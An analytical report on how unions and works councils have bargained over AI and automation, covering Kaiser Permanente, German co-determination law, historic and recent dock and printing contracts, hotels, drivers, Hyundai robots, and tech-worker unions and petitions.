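The contract expired on 30 September, and the Alliance unions struck for five days in October. Kaiser's senior managers walked away from national bargaining on 15 December, according to the Alliance of Health Care Unions' *The Alliance will not be divided! It's time for a fair contract!* About 31,000 nurses and other specialists in California and Hawaii went on strike on 26 January 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Kaiser Health Staff Strike Over Unfair Labor Practice Claims* (2026). The strike lasted four weeks.

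The unions eventually accepted the general pay rise Kaiser had offered in October, 21.5% over four years. *Alliance union agreements ratified* (Holmes and Peasnall, 2026) gives Kaiser's view that a bigger rise would have made care less affordable and that moving the talks to local bargaining broke the deadlock. By mid-April workers had ratified 52 local contracts, which cover more than 61,000 employees according to Kaiser Permanente's *Alliance unions ratify new contracts* (2026). The parties attached the AI agreement to each contract.

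The AI terms may have survived because both sides valued them, or because they committed Kaiser to so little that nobody needed to reopen them. But the dispute weakened the national relationship that the task force depends on. Kaiser now negotiates separately with each local union, and the parties have promised only to discuss how to "reconstitute" their partnership.

Kaiser and the Alliance had 120 days from ratification, until roughly mid-August 2026, to set up the task force. In late September, MIT Sloan reported that Kaiser was upgrading its project database. Neither side seems to have published a recommendation from the task force, so there is no public evidence yet that it has changed a decision. The MIT Sloan article also lists as a research finding that front-line workers were more receptive to AI when union representatives reassured them. In the case study itself, union negotiators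 made this argument and managers seemed to accept it, but although it is plausible, nobody tested it.

### Nurses and therapists in open dispute

Other health-care unions have sought limits on AI through strikes and pickets, including some at Kaiser. About 2,400 mental health professionals in northern California held a one-day strike on 18 March 2026, according to People's World's *Kaiser mental health therapists strike to uphold patient care* (2026). Their contract had expired in September 2025. Their union, the National Union of Healthcare Workers (NUHW), is not part of the Alliance.

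The therapists want a sentence stating that the intention of new technologies such as AI "is not to replace" clinicians. NUHW's *Following Special Hearing, San Francisco Becomes First City to Pass Resolution* (2026) says Kaiser has accepted this wording in southern California but refuses it in the north. The union also objects to proposals that would let Kaiser lay off clinicians while sending more patients to outside contractors, and decide alone how to organise mental health care.

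Kaiser denies that it plans to replace anyone. Kaiser Permanente (2026) says that its AI tools do not make care decisions, that the disputed layoff language has been in its contracts for decades, and that it has never cut its mental health clinicians in northern California. It also says it has doubled its mental health workforce in ten years. Given this record, mass layoffs seem unlikely soon. The record doesn't explain why Kaiser won't repeat a statement of intent that it has already signed elsewhere. The company may worry that an arbitrator would read more into the statement than the company intended.

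Sims and Smith told staff in *Kaiser Permanente and NUHW move to mediation* (2026) that the union had rejected a Kaiser proposal on AI. Four days of mediation in August brought no progress. San Francisco officials took up the therapists' complaints at a July hearing covered in KQED's *‘Unacceptable’: San Francisco Officials Question Kaiser’s Approach to AI in Mental Health* (2026). On 1 September the city's Board of Supervisors voted unanimously to ask Kaiser to withdraw its demands. The city can't order Kaiser to accept a contract term, but Kaiser is the largest health insurer for city employees, so it has some commercial reason to consider the city's opinion.

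The California Nurses Association, which represents more than 25,000 Kaiser nurses, picketed 22 sites that same day. According to The Almanac, the union wants nurses to have a role in deciding how Kaiser tests and introduces AI. The Alliance obtained a similar but weaker role through its subgroup. The nurses' association is openly adversarial but still asks to participate, so a union's tactics are a poor guide to whether it wants to keep AI out. Kaiser Permanente's *We continue normal operations as CNA conducts picketing* (2026) stresses that its nurses are among the best paid in the country, which is relevant to the wage talks but not to the nurses' role in decisions about AI.

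These nurses already object to being monitored. In The Markup's *Kaiser Permanente nurses say technology is making their jobs and patient care* (2026), seven current and former staff of Kaiser's advice lines said that managers routinely criticise nurses who spend more than 15 minutes on a call. They also said that call times count towards monthly scores and that AI systems have rated their empathy and tone of voice. Seven people are too few to show how common this is, but a nurse worried about a 15-minute limit has an obvious reason to end a difficult call early.

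Nurses at three New York hospital systems went on strike on 12 January 2026, and about 10,500 of them ratified contracts with AI protections on 11 February (Fortune, 2026). The last group stayed on strike for 41 days. *After 41 days historic nurse strike ends*, from the New York State Nurses Association (NYSNA), says that more than 20,000 nurses at 12 private hospitals now have their first contractual safeguards against AI.

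The nurses were also fighting over staffing, health benefits and pay, so it is hard to credit the strike with any particular clause. The hospitals may have found AI one of the cheaper points to concede. Confrontation has also had mixed results. The New York nurses won contract terms after weeks without wages, while Kaiser's therapists still had no contract a year after their last one expired.

The Alliance could take a gentler approach partly because a separate agreement already covered layoffs, so its members could discuss AI without arguing much about job losses. The therapists are still trying to get AI's effect on jobs into their contract, so an advisory committee would probably not satisfy them. For other unions, the better lesson from Kaiser may be to secure jobs first and then discuss how to use the technology.

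### What German works councils can block

In any German workplace with at least five employees, staff can elect a works council. Its strongest legal right is co-determination, which means management and the council must decide a matter jointly. Brenscheidt's guide for personnel executives, *Negotiating AI Works Agreements in Germany* (2026), calls this a veto.

If the council and the employer can't agree, either can take the matter to a conciliation board, made up of equal numbers from each side and a neutral chair. The board's decision binds both. A council can therefore delay a system and win conditions on its use, but the board may approve the system over its objections. This still gives workers far more power than Kaiser's task force, because the employer can't go ahead with the system while the talks continue.

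A works council's power depends on what an AI system does. *Works Council Rights in AI Implementation Projects* (2026), an overview for employers by the law firm Covington, sets out the main rights.

| What the employer plans | The council's right | Can the employer go ahead without agreement? |
|---|---|---|
| Software capable of monitoring employees' behaviour or performance | Co-determination | No, unless the conciliation board approves |
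| Rules on employees' conduct when they use AI | Co-determination | No, unless the board approves |
| AI-based principles for assessing staff, or guidelines for selecting them | Co-determination | No, unless the board approves |
| A new AI system that will change how people work | Information and consultation | Yes, after consulting |
| A major reorganisation because of AI | Consultation, plus negotiation over compensation | Yes, but the council can force a compensation plan |

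The first row covers much more than it seems to, because Germany's Federal Labour Court considers whether a system can monitor people, whatever the employer intends. Many AI tools record who used them, when and for what, so a writing assistant may need consent even if no manager plans to read the logs. Employers are understandably frustrated that the rule can delay a fairly harmless product. But, as with workplace cameras, limits on using the data are hard to enforce once it exists.

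Councils have less power over job cuts. If a company wants to close a department because software can do its work, the council can demand talks and obtain compensation for the people affected, but it can't stop the closure. It can still use its say over monitoring to bargain over jobs. The company will probably want a quick agreement on the software's data settings, and it may offer retraining or a promise about staffing to get one.

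Under the Alliance agreement, Kaiser would inform the union about a tool like the call-scoring software its nurses described, the task force could discuss it, and Kaiser could then switch it on. A German hospital operator, by contrast, would need its council's consent first, and the council could demand that managers see only team averages. The two sides might never negotiate over empathy scores, because the EU's AI Act bans most workplace systems that infer emotions from a person's voice.

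### Paying for an expert

A works council may have to assess a system that its members don't understand. Brenscheidt points out that the employer usually holds the vendor's documents and its internal assessments, while the council sees only what the employer discloses. Even the employer may not know how proprietary software reaches its results.

Since 2021, German law has not required works councils to prove that they need an outside expert when they have to assess the introduction or use of AI. The employer pays for the expert, but the two sides must still agree on who it is and what the work will cost, so an unwilling employer can cause delays.

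The rule also gives both sides a reason to argue about what AI is. If a new scheduling program counts as AI, the council can have an expert almost automatically, but if it is ordinary software, the council must first show why it needs one. In the Weizenbaum Institute's surveys of German companies, 28% of councils reported disputes over the definition of AI in 2025, up from 22% a year earlier (Krzywdzinski and Wotschack, 2026, *The Growing Use of AI in the Workplace*). Only 17% had used the right to an expert, compared with 16% in 2024.

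### Court rulings and a planned reform

Courts have started to define the limits of these rights. In January 2024 the Hamburg labour court rejected a works council's attempt to stop a company from letting staff use ChatGPT. The employees used their own accounts through a web browser and the employer could not see what they typed, so the court concluded that the employer had not introduced a means of monitoring them. It also treated the company's AI guidelines as instructions about how to do the work rather than rules of conduct, so the council had no right to co-determine them.

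The ruling is narrower than it first appears. The monitoring right would probably apply when a company buys its own licences, because the company can often see who uses the software. When workers use private accounts, the employer loses track of where its confidential data goes, so few large companies would want to rely on such accounts just to avoid a negotiation.

An earlier decision matters more to big employers. In 2022 the Federal Labour Court held that introducing Microsoft Office 365 across a company was a matter for the central works council, not the council at each site. A company can reach one agreement for the whole workforce, which saves a lot of time, but a site with unusual concerns loses its separate say. In a 2024 decision more favourable to workers, the court held that a retailer's headset system needed works council consent because managers could listen in, even though nothing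 was recorded.

Politicians may go further than the judges. Covington reports that Germany's governing coalition wants to make it easier and faster for employers to introduce AI, and that the coalition expects employers' associations and unions to develop proposals. The coalition says it will respect co-determination, so the practical question is probably how long a works council may delay AI's introduction.

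Reform might be unnecessary if more companies wrote better agreements. Brenscheidt advises employers to sign one master agreement that sorts AI by use, such as decision support or profiling, instead of negotiating over every product. The agreement should also distinguish material changes, which reopen negotiations, from minor updates, which require only notice and a short review. The two sides will still argue over which updates are material, but they will have a procedure for it.

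Works councils and unions can divide the negotiating between them, as they do at Deutsche Telekom, the former state telephone monopoly. Its works councils have long negotiated limits on how managers may use data about individual call-centre staff, and the union ver.di has repeatedly won agreements that rule out compulsory redundancies for fixed periods. The company has still shrunk its German workforce, largely through early retirement and voluntary severance.

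Together these agreements cover more than a works council or a union could achieve alone, because a works council can't call a strike and a union has no legal right to approve a monitoring system. Deutsche Telekom also published ethical guidelines for AI in 2018, but a company can rewrite its guidelines at any time, whereas it must negotiate to change an agreement during its term.

### How often councils take part

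The Weizenbaum surveys show how far practice falls short of the law. Krzywdzinski and Wotschack's team interviewed managers at 385 German companies in 2024 and 440 in 2025, and works council members at just over half of them. The companies had at least 50 employees and came from industries where AI is relatively useful, so the results don't describe the whole economy. The share using AI in regular operations rose from 50% to 62%.

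In 2025, 53% of German works councils said they were involved in introducing new technology, but only 35% said they were involved in planning it. Neither figure had changed significantly since 2024. The 35% is disappointing because German law requires employers to inform and consult the council while they are still planning. It also suggests that Kaiser's unions will find early involvement hard to get, since German councils often don't get it despite having a legal right to it.

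Councils seem to be catching up in other ways. The share that had done nothing to learn about AI fell from 70% to 51%, and the number of companies with a specific AI agreement rose from 4 to 31. A change in the sample could explain part of this increase, but the trend is real, because the number also rose from 2 to 12 among the 160 companies surveyed in both years. Still, only about 13% of the 233 councils interviewed in 2025 had such an agreement.

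The surveys also asked managers what they did with the time that AI saved. Companies could give several answers.

| Use of productivity gains, 2025 | Share of companies that use AI and report gains |
|---|---|
| Improve products and remove errors | 82% |
| Reduce overtime | 70% |
| Create more challenging jobs | 68% |
| Reduce the intensity of work | 47% |
| Cut staff | 40% |

Krzywdzinski and Wotschack rightly object to equating productivity gains with job cuts. But 40% is a large share, and the figure comes from managers, who may prefer to talk about better products. Less overtime can also hurt workers who rely on the extra pay. However, most managers and council members saw no overall effect on employment so far, though about a third saw a slight decline.

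The surveys can't show whether works councils kept job losses modest, because every company surveyed had one. To find out, researchers would need to compare these companies with similar ones that had no council. Economists have attempted this comparison for industrial robots and for the adoption of technology more generally.

Comparing active councils with inactive ones doesn't solve the problem. In the 2024 survey, employees accepted AI more readily where the council was involved, and Brenscheidt gives employers this as a reason to cooperate. Involvement may well build trust, but a company with good managers and secure jobs is also more likely to involve its council, and its employees would probably have worried less about AI anyway.

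## What have dock, hotel, transport and factory workers secured against machines?

Most AI agreements are too new for anyone to know how they will affect the workers they cover, but the results are known for similar bargains that dockers and printers made over machines in the 1960s and 1970s.

### The West Coast dockers' bargain of 1960

Before shipping containers, dockers worked in gangs and loaded loose cargo in slings. On the US West Coast, their union, the International Longshoremen's and Warehousemen's Union (ILWU), had won limits on the size of a load, minimum gang sizes, and rules that could require employers to have the same cargo handled twice. The union gave up most of these rules in October 1960. The Pacific Maritime Association's *Memorandum of Agreement on Mechanization and Modernization* (1960) let employers use labour-saving machines and stop hiring "unnecessary men", provided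 they didn't overload any individual. If the two sides disagreed about staffing for a new method, the employer could use its own numbers until the grievance procedure settled the dispute.

In return, employers agreed to pay $5 million a year for five and a half years into a fund that already held $1.5 million. The fund paid for benefits such as early retirement and guaranteed dockers pay for a minimum number of hours a week if the new methods left them short of work. Only "fully registered" dockers qualified, and the guarantee did not cover work lost to a fall in trade.

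Trade grew instead, and the fund proved larger than necessary. Carlsson and Stallone (1996), in *Mechanization on the Waterfront*, criticise the deal, which they think divided the workforce into tiers. They report that $13 million remained in 1966, when dockers received bonuses of $1,200 and the guarantee lapsed. Between 1960 and 1970, according to Air Freight News (2023), container tonnage rose from 494,000 to 8.7 million, but the number of registered West Coast dockers fell by only 10%, from 16,002 to 14,381. On the East and Gulf Coasts, where dockers resisted mechanisation for longer, the number fell by 35%. The boom in Asian trade would have favoured Pacific ports anyway, so the West Coast union's cooperation may not explain the difference.

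The 1960 deal protected dockers' incomes better than their claim to new kinds of work. Warehouse workers, some of them Teamsters, could pack and unpack containers. The dockers struck over this in 1971 and closed the ports for a total of 134 days. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Pacific Longshore Workers, August 1969–July 1975* (1974) describes what they won. Fully registered dockers got a guarantee of 36 hours' pay a week, and a lower class of dockers got 18. Employers also agreed to a charge of $1 a ton on containers that other workers had packed near the port, but a federal judge struck it down within months. The next contract, in 1973, covered about 13,000 people and let the registered workforce shrink only by attrition.

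### Jobs for life at the New York newspapers

New York's newspaper printers began with much more control over machines than the dockers had. They held a virtual veto over automation, according to *A Useful and Remunerative Job* (Freeman, 2021), a history of the city's unions. A 114-day strike in 1962–63 won them a ban on layoffs caused by typesetting tape and a share of the savings from it. They later demanded half the wage savings from a computer at the *New York Post*, and the paper got rid of it, according to Time's *Newsmen v. Printers*.

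The printers' veto depended on the papers being unable to publish without them. When the printers started a slowdown at the *Daily News* in 1974, managers got the paper out anyway. After an 18-day lockout, the union signed an eleven-year contract with the *News* and the *Times*. About 1,800 printers received jobs for life, six months' paid leave and a $2,500 bonus if they agreed to retire. In return, the papers gained an unlimited right to automate and to cut the workforce by attrition. Time's *New York Goes Modern* reported that members approved the contract by 1,009 votes to 41.

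The *Times* printed its last issue set on Linotype machines in July 1978, according to History of Information's *"The New York Times" and "NY Daily News" Introduce Typesetting Automation*. In a 1981 interview reproduced in History Matters' *They Have Largely Destroyed The Pride Of Craft*, Helen Zalph, a printer at the *Daily News*, said that half the printers had gone and that the rest could do almost double the work. She was grateful for the guarantee but missed the craft. The union could no longer police its work, because nobody could see when a reporter corrected a story on a screen. By 2012 only one of the printers covered by the guarantee was still on the *Times* payroll, according to a *Vanity Fair* article quoted in History of Information's *The International Typographical Union Local No. 6 Goes on Strike*.

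The guarantee was worth money to the people who had it. CWA reported that Detroit's newspapers later offered $70,000 each to about 90 printers with similar guarantees to retire early.

### Did the occupations survive?

Both unions protected the people who were already employed, but neither contract reserved jobs for the next generation. Newspaper composing rooms emptied within a few years and the occupation disappeared, while West Coast dock work shrank and then recovered. An ILWU-commissioned study, cited by SupplyChainBrain, counted roughly 13,000 jobs at the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach, about as many as the 1973 contract covered on the whole coast. The two counts may define a docker differently, but the occupation clearly survived.

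New York's dockers had an experience closer to the printers'. A 1964 agreement guaranteed regular dockers 1,600 hours' pay a year in exchange for smaller gangs. Freeman reports that by 1989 some 8,000 dockers moved 50% more goods than 35,000 had 35 years earlier. Each docker was handling more than six times as much cargo, so the 50% rise in trade was far too small to preserve the jobs. Freeman nevertheless calls the security that the city's printers and dockers enjoyed "a magnificent accomplishment".

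Demand probably explains more of these differences than the contracts do. Containers made shipping so cheap that Pacific trade multiplied, but a newspaper doesn't need much more type when typesetting gets cheaper. A layoff ban for today's support staff or translators would protect those workers whether or not demand grows. Whether employers replace them when they leave will depend largely on how much more of the work customers buy when it gets cheaper.

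In 1962, New York's construction electricians won a basic week of 25 hours, although with overtime they still worked at least 30. To help pay for it, their union let employers use more apprentices and recruited 1,020, including more than 200 African-Americans and Puerto Ricans in a trade that had largely excluded them. The shorter week created fewer jobs than expected, and no other union in the city matched it.

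### What the East Coast dockers won in 2025

The International Longshoremen's Association (ILA) represents dockers from Maine to Texas. Its members struck for three days in October 2024 and approved a new contract the following February with nearly 99% of the vote, according to Schuler (2025), *East and Gulf Coast Ports Avoid Chaos*. The contract raises pay by 62% over six years and covers 24,000 workers, according to FreightWaves' *ILA, port employers sign historic 6-year contract*. The Maritime Executive's *ILA Members Ratify 6 Year Contract with Accommodations for Technology* reports both the union president's claim that the contract gave "full protections against automation" and press reports of a compromise. The contract, published by the employers' alliance, USMX (2026), supports the press reports.

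| Technology | Rule until September 2030 |
|---|---|
| Terminals and cargo-handling equipment "devoid of human interaction" | Barred |
| Remotely operated ship-to-shore cranes, which load and unload ships | Barred |
| Automation or AI that performs clerical functions | Barred |
| New gantry cranes, which stack containers in the yard | Allowed, even by remote control, with at least one operator per crane when ships and trucks are being served at once |
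| Rail-mounted gantry cranes already in use | Allowed, with their current staffing |
| Other new technology | Allowed after agreement or arbitration |

The ban on full automation was already in the previous contract, from 2018, as FreightWaves reported at the time. It does not cover a yard where one person watches ten machines, because such a yard is not "devoid of human interaction". The rule of one operator per crane does more to protect jobs. At a terminal in Bayonne, New Jersey, employers could assign several cranes to one worker, who moved the containers by video link, according to Labor Notes' *Longshore Deal Secures New Automation Language and Big Pay Bump*. That article, published before the contract text was public, said the new staffing would apply to existing cranes too, but the final text exempts them. In Virginia, the 116 semi-automated cranes already in place can therefore keep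 their current staffing, while the 36 the port plans to add would each need an operator at busy times.

An ILA employer must notify the union before it buys new technology. Local negotiators then have 120 days to agree on staffing and protections for workers. If they fail, a national committee with three members from each side has 30 days to resolve the dispute, which otherwise goes to arbitration within another 30. The arbitrator must rule within 30 days of the hearing. The whole process can take about seven months plus the hearing, and the employer may well be able to introduce the machine at the end of it. ILA employers have to wait until the process ends, whereas West Coast employers in 1960 could impose their own staffing while a dispute continued.

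If an audit finds that a terminal has broken the technology rules, the terminal pays $10,000 a day into a fund for the dockers. If it refuses to acknowledge the breach, the dockers can stop working for it. Few AI clauses in other industries set a fine in advance.

The clerical rules matter most for AI. Employers may not use "automation or artificial intelligence or quantum computing" to perform clerical functions. Clerks must confirm every truck movement at the gate by eye and in real time, whatever the appointment system shows. Under the same article, tools such as text-reading cameras go to the joint committee, so software can presumably assist a clerk but not replace one. Some clerks also get read-only access to the terminal's operating system to check who made each entry. The game performers sought comparable information about generated characters but did not get it.

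East Coast dockers also receive a share of the savings from containers. Shipping companies have paid a royalty of $1 a ton since 1960 on containerised cargo that ILA members did not pack, and another $1 a ton since 1977. Dockers receive both as extra pay, and separate charges fund their health care. Employers had been keeping half of the royalties above a certain tonnage. Labor Notes estimates that ending this practice could bring each worker at a busy port tens of thousands of dollars more a year. A charge per ton avoids the usual argument about how much of a productivity gain came from the machine. A support team's union could ask for a similar charge, such as a few cents for each conversation that a chatbot handles alone.

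### Are automated ports more productive?

Employers want automation mainly because they have run out of land. Peter Tirschwell's *Now Comes the Hard Part of the Dockworkers Fight* (2024) argues that port operators can afford the 62% pay rise but cannot sustain the low productivity that work rules cause. He writes that the United States had opened only one new container terminal since 2009, so existing ones must handle more. USMX's *Port Modernization and Investment in Technology* (2024) says that one terminal with modern cranes, previously limited to 775,000 containers, has nearly doubled its volume.

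There is decent evidence that port automation saves space, but much weaker evidence that it speeds up work. In 2021 the International Transport Forum, an intergovernmental body, reviewed the world's 53 partly automated terminals, which had about 4% of global capacity. It concluded that they were no more productive than conventional ones, and that a port's size, location and organisation mattered more, according to Freight News. Hansa's *Case for port automation not entirely convincing* (2021) says "It all depends". In a survey described in *Container terminal automation*, senior managers at automated terminals were more positive, reporting that most of the benefits they had expected did materialise. They know their terminals well but have some reason to defend an expensive decision.

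GAO's *Port Technology*, by auditors who work for Congress, helps to reconcile these findings. The auditors interviewed 34 port authorities, terminal operators and other industry bodies in the United States and abroad. Most said automation could increase a terminal's capacity, partly because automated cranes stack containers closer together. But two operators said their automated equipment was still slower than conventional equipment after several years. A few American ports and operators said such equipment could take 10 to 20 years or more to pay for itself, by which time it would need replacing. Most interviewees said automated gates and other data systems had improved performance.

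This suggests that shippers are complaining about the wrong rules. The case for automated cranes is mixed, so requiring staff for each one may not reduce productivity much. The case for automated gates is stronger, and the ILA's contract is strictest about gates. Requiring a clerk to check by eye what a camera has already read may catch some errors, but at many terminals it probably just adds cost.

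Consumers bear much of that cost, because cargo bound for the United States has few alternatives to American ports. S&P Global notes that no American port is among the world's 50 most productive, but adds that this may make little competitive difference.

The effect on jobs is also disputed. In their West Coast contract, employers and the ILWU accept that robotic terminals will displace some dock work, according to the Pacific Maritime Association's *PMA-ILWU Contract*. Two terminals in southern California have automated heavily. Employers say the two handle more containers per acre and have given dockers more work, according to AJOT, a trade journal. The study the ILWU commissioned found that automation at these terminals had eliminated nearly 5% of jobs at the two ports, or about 600. Both claims could be true if the automated terminals took cargo from neighbouring terminals, because dockers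 would then gain hours at the automated terminals but lose more elsewhere.

### Hotels and casinos

Hotel and casino unions have generally accepted new technology and bargained over notice and compensation. Under the contracts that Las Vegas casino workers won in 2023, anyone whose job disappears because of "technology or AI" gets $2,000 for each year of service. That wording avoids arguments over whether a check-in kiosk counts as AI. The contracts also require advance notice of technology that affects jobs, and training for the new jobs it creates.

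The severance is a modest deterrent. A housekeeper with ten years' service would get $20,000, which the casino would recover in about five months if she costs it $50,000 a year. She would get nothing if the technology only made her job worse. The Center for American Progress describes housekeepers at one hotel who said a room-assignment app stopped them from planning their own work and left out information they needed. Notice is more useful than severance in such a case, because the union can object before the hotel depends on the app.

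A longer notice period may be spreading. AllMind's *Enhanced job security*, a machine-written summary for investors, describes a hotel contract that requires 120 days of notice and bargaining before any new technology or AI is introduced. The summary is a poor basis for judging the clause because it doesn't name the union or the hotels, or quote any of the wording. The most important thing to check in the contract is how it handles disputes still unresolved after 120 days. Under the dockers' contract, an unresolved dispute goes to a committee and then to an arbitrator. If the hotel contract has no such step, a hotel could introduce the technology without agreement once the 120 days are over.

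### Drivers and driverless vehicles

A union contract gives truck drivers little protection if the company that replaces them has never employed a union member. The Teamsters have therefore asked legislators for help. Mills Rodrigo reports that California's legislature passed a Teamsters-backed ban on self-driving trucks without a human aboard, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed twice, and that Colorado's governor vetoed a similar bill in 2025. In his first veto message, Newsom argued that state regulators already had enough authority over the trucks.

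Peter Finn, a Teamsters vice-president, told Mills Rodrigo that the union objects to systems whose only purpose is to eliminate labour costs without sharing the gains, not to technology that enhances work or creates jobs. Requiring a person in every cab would remove most of the financial reason to automate, much as requiring one operator per crane does. Dockers could negotiate their crane rule with employers who needed them back at work, but the Teamsters had to persuade governors, who had no such need.

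In 1961, New York City's transit agency planned to test a subway shuttle train with no crew. Freeman writes that the Transport Workers Union threatened to shut down the whole system, and that its next contract barred layoffs and required a motorman on board during the trial. The agency found the savings disappointing and eventually abandoned the train.

### Hyundai and the humanoid robots

Hyundai Motor's union in South Korea wants a veto over the use of humanoid robots. In January 2026 Hyundai presented a production version of Atlas, a humanoid robot made by its subsidiary Boston Dynamics. In response, the union told members that no such robot could enter a workplace without an agreement between labour and management. Hyundai argues that robots will take over dangerous and repetitive tasks while people train and supervise them.

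Hyundai plans to use Atlas first at its plant in Georgia, from 2028, to sort parts for the assembly line. The Korean union doesn't represent the workers there, so its demand won't face its main test until Hyundai wants to use the robots in Korea. The union could probably delay them for a long time, since it can halt most of Hyundai's Korean production. But if the robots work well in Georgia, Hyundai will have a reason to build more of its cars there, a shift the union has also objected to.

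### Who has the power to bargain?

Unions that can stop an entire operation have won the most control over machines. In November 2026 about 250 watchmen at the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach nearly went on strike. They control the terminal gates and make up about 2% of the ports' workers. Employers said a strike would disrupt terminals that handle more than half of the ports' cargo (MarineLink, *Los Angeles, Long Beach Port Workers Extend Labor Negotiations*, 2026). More than 110 trade associations called for a deal (Schuler, *More Than 110 Trade Groups Urge Deal*, 2026), and the two sides soon reached one (The Maritime Executive, *LA/Long Beach Terminals Reach Deal With Union Watchmen to Avoid Strike*, 2026).

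Control of a bottleneck is worth much less if the employer can wait out a strike or get the work done elsewhere.

| Workers | Could a strike stop the operation? | Could the employer do without them? | What they got |
|---|---|---|---|
| East Coast dockers, 2025 | Yes, along the whole coast | Hardly | Limits on machines, with fines |
| New York printers, 1974 | Not any more | Yes, by using computers | Jobs for life, but little say over machines |
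| Las Vegas casino staff, 2023 | Largely, especially during big events | Not easily, since the hotels can't move | Notice, training and severance |
| US truck drivers | Only at unionised firms | Yes, by using other firms | Bills that governors vetoed |
| Hyundai workers in Korea, 2026 | Yes, in Korea | Partly, by building cars in Georgia | No test of their demand yet |

Most office workers are in no better a position than the printers were in 1974. Their employers can often put off a report for a week or send the work to another country in seconds. AI can also do a growing share of their work during a strike, as computers did when they produced the *Daily News*. An office union that wants job guarantees should probably ask for them while managers still struggle without its members.

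Some office staff do control a bottleneck. A company soon notices if nobody runs its payroll or keeps its network going, and a hospital can't easily replace a pharmacist whose approval the law requires. Technicians who maintain a trading system have more leverage than the analysts who use it, even if the analysts earn more. But few of these people belong to a union, and many could find a better job more easily than organise a strike.

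Office workers can gain bargaining power from colleagues in other jobs. The historian Marc Levinson describes a 2012 dispute at West Coast ports in which thousands of dockers honoured picket lines to protect the jobs of office clerks who processed information about containers. The ILA's ban on clerical AI works in much the same way, because crane drivers and clerks belong to the same union. Insurance clerks rarely have such colleagues, and American law generally forbids a union from striking to put pressure on someone else's employer.

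## What do workers do where few belong to a union?

Technology workers use AI more than people in most other fields, but few have a union contract. The best-known exceptions are at two unusual employers: Microsoft, which agreed not to oppose unions at its game studios, and the University of California, a public body that has bargained with unions for decades. Elsewhere, workers have tried petitions, strikes over severance, and unions that their employer is free to ignore. Many unions also ask legislators for what they can't get in a contract.

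### Game testers at Microsoft

In January 2023, more than 300 game testers at ZeniMax, the Microsoft-owned company behind *Fallout* and *The Elder Scrolls*, formed the first union at a Microsoft game studio. They settled terms on AI in December 2023, but Speed Matters' *ZeniMax Workers United-CWA members ratify historic first contract* reports that the full contract took over two years of bargaining. Members ratified it in June 2025.

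The AI terms commit ZeniMax to using tools that support people's abilities and don't harm workers. A union could more easily enforce the narrower requirements described in NABET-CWA's *ZeniMax Workers Reach Agreement with Microsoft on Contractors and AI*. The company must notify the union when AI may affect members' work, and must bargain over the impacts if the union asks. Axios describes this as a duty to negotiate before deploying new tools, but the union's own summary mentions only bargaining over the impacts. If Microsoft wanted a bot to play through levels overnight, the testers could negotiate over retraining and workloads but probably couldn't prevent its use.

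In the same week, the union brought 77 contract workers into the bargaining unit, 23 of them as permanent employees. This may protect the testers as much as the AI clause does, because contractors would otherwise be the easiest workers for a studio to drop when it adopts testing software.

The clause creates a duty to bargain over the impact of AI tools, but it gives the union little say over job cuts that free up money for data centres. Within weeks of the ratification, Microsoft, which was spending heavily on AI, announced about 9,000 job cuts across the company and cancelled a game at a ZeniMax studio.

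Microsoft signed its first neutrality agreement with the Communications Workers of America in 2022, when it was seeking regulators' approval to buy the game company Activision Blizzard and had reason to want political goodwill. More than 2,000 of its game workers have since joined the union. NABET-CWA's *Nothing Stops a Blizzard* describes a later contract, with its own rules on AI, for over 60 testers at Blizzard. Few other technology companies have promised to stay neutral, so these contracts are weak evidence that testers elsewhere could win the same terms.

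### IT staff at the University of California

The university's IT staff share a contract with health-care and research workers. It covers about 21,000 people, all represented by University Professional and Technical Employees (UPTE). Members ratified the contract in November 2025 with 98% in favour, after four strikes, according to the Santa Barbara Independent's *UC Workers Ratify Best Contract Yet After Four Strikes and 17 Months* (2025).

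In May 2026 another 2,100 IT workers voted to join UPTE-CWA. They named AI governance as a key issue, along with layoff protection and pay, according to NABET-CWA's *IT Workers Join UPTE-CWA, Form Largest Tech Union in the Country*. The unit would have 8,400 IT staff once the state labour board recognised the new members.

The contract's most useful protections against AI are general job-security rules. UPTE's *Join the TECH UNION at UC* lists layoffs by seniority, a right to an open position before any layoff, and up to three years of rehire rights. A database administrator can use these without proving that software caused the layoff. The university also can't replace employees with contractors, but this rule may not stop it from buying software that does the same work. On AI itself, UPTE promises new members only the ability to bargain.

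The new members avoided the long fight for a first contract by joining an existing unit. They also had a strong financial reason to join. The annual rises that UPTE lists from 2019 to 2026 compound to at least 53% for its IT members and about 30% for unrepresented technology staff, although the second figure excludes any local raises. California law also bars public employers from discouraging staff from joining a union, whereas a private software company can legally spend months urging its engineers to vote against one.

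### Petitions and unions without bargaining rights

American law protects most employees who act together over working conditions, even if they have no union. A petition is one of the easiest ways to use that right. In November 2025 more than 1,000 Amazon employees signed an open letter to the chief executive, Andy Jassy, warning of damage to "democracy, our jobs, and the earth" (Paoli, 2025, *More than 1,000 Amazon employees sign open letter warning the company’s AI*). They asked for "ethical AI working groups" that would give staff a voice in how the company uses AI (LeadDev, 2025, *Amazon employees demand a voice in AI decisions amid layoff fears*).

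The signatories ranged from IT staff to Whole Foods workers and gave their job titles but not their names. In 2020 Amazon had fired two leaders of Amazon Employees for Climate Justice, the group behind the letter, and it later settled their case. Signing anonymously is safer, though it makes a petition easier to dismiss. Amazon had about 350,000 corporate employees, so the signatories would have been only about 0.3% of them even if all had been office staff.

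*Amazon Employees Say Its AI Strategy Threatens Jobs and the Environment* (Shibu, 2025) reports that Amazon defended its climate and AI investments. The company doesn't appear to have set up the working groups employees had asked for, and in January 2026 it announced another 16,000 corporate job cuts. Petitions have worked better when companies were competing for engineers. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees protested against a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage, and Google let the contract lapse.

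The Alphabet Workers Union, founded in 2021, accepts employees and contractors of Google's parent company. It has well over 1,000 members in a workforce of more than 180,000. It has never won an election to represent Google's employees as a whole, so Google doesn't have to negotiate with it. Lawyers call a union in this position a minority or pre-majority union.

Such a union can still publicise problems, help members file legal charges and run campaigns. Its members campaigned for contractors who were paid as little as $10 an hour to rate search results, and the contractors' employer raised pay to about $14 or more in 2023. In early 2025, more than 1,000 Google workers signed a petition asking the company to offer voluntary buyouts before forcing anyone out. Google offered buyouts in several divisions that year but remained free to lay people off. It may have planned the buyouts anyway,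 because they also help an employer avoid bad publicity.

### Moderators and data workers

Content moderators remove violent, sexual or otherwise prohibited posts from social media. Their decisions also provide examples for training the software that may replace them. In 2025 TikTok decided to close its moderation team in Berlin and give the work to AI and outside contractors. Eurofound's *TikTok, Internal restructuring in Germany* (2025) puts the job losses at 150 moderators and 15 live-streaming staff, out of 400 employees in the city. The company said it wanted more efficient workflows.

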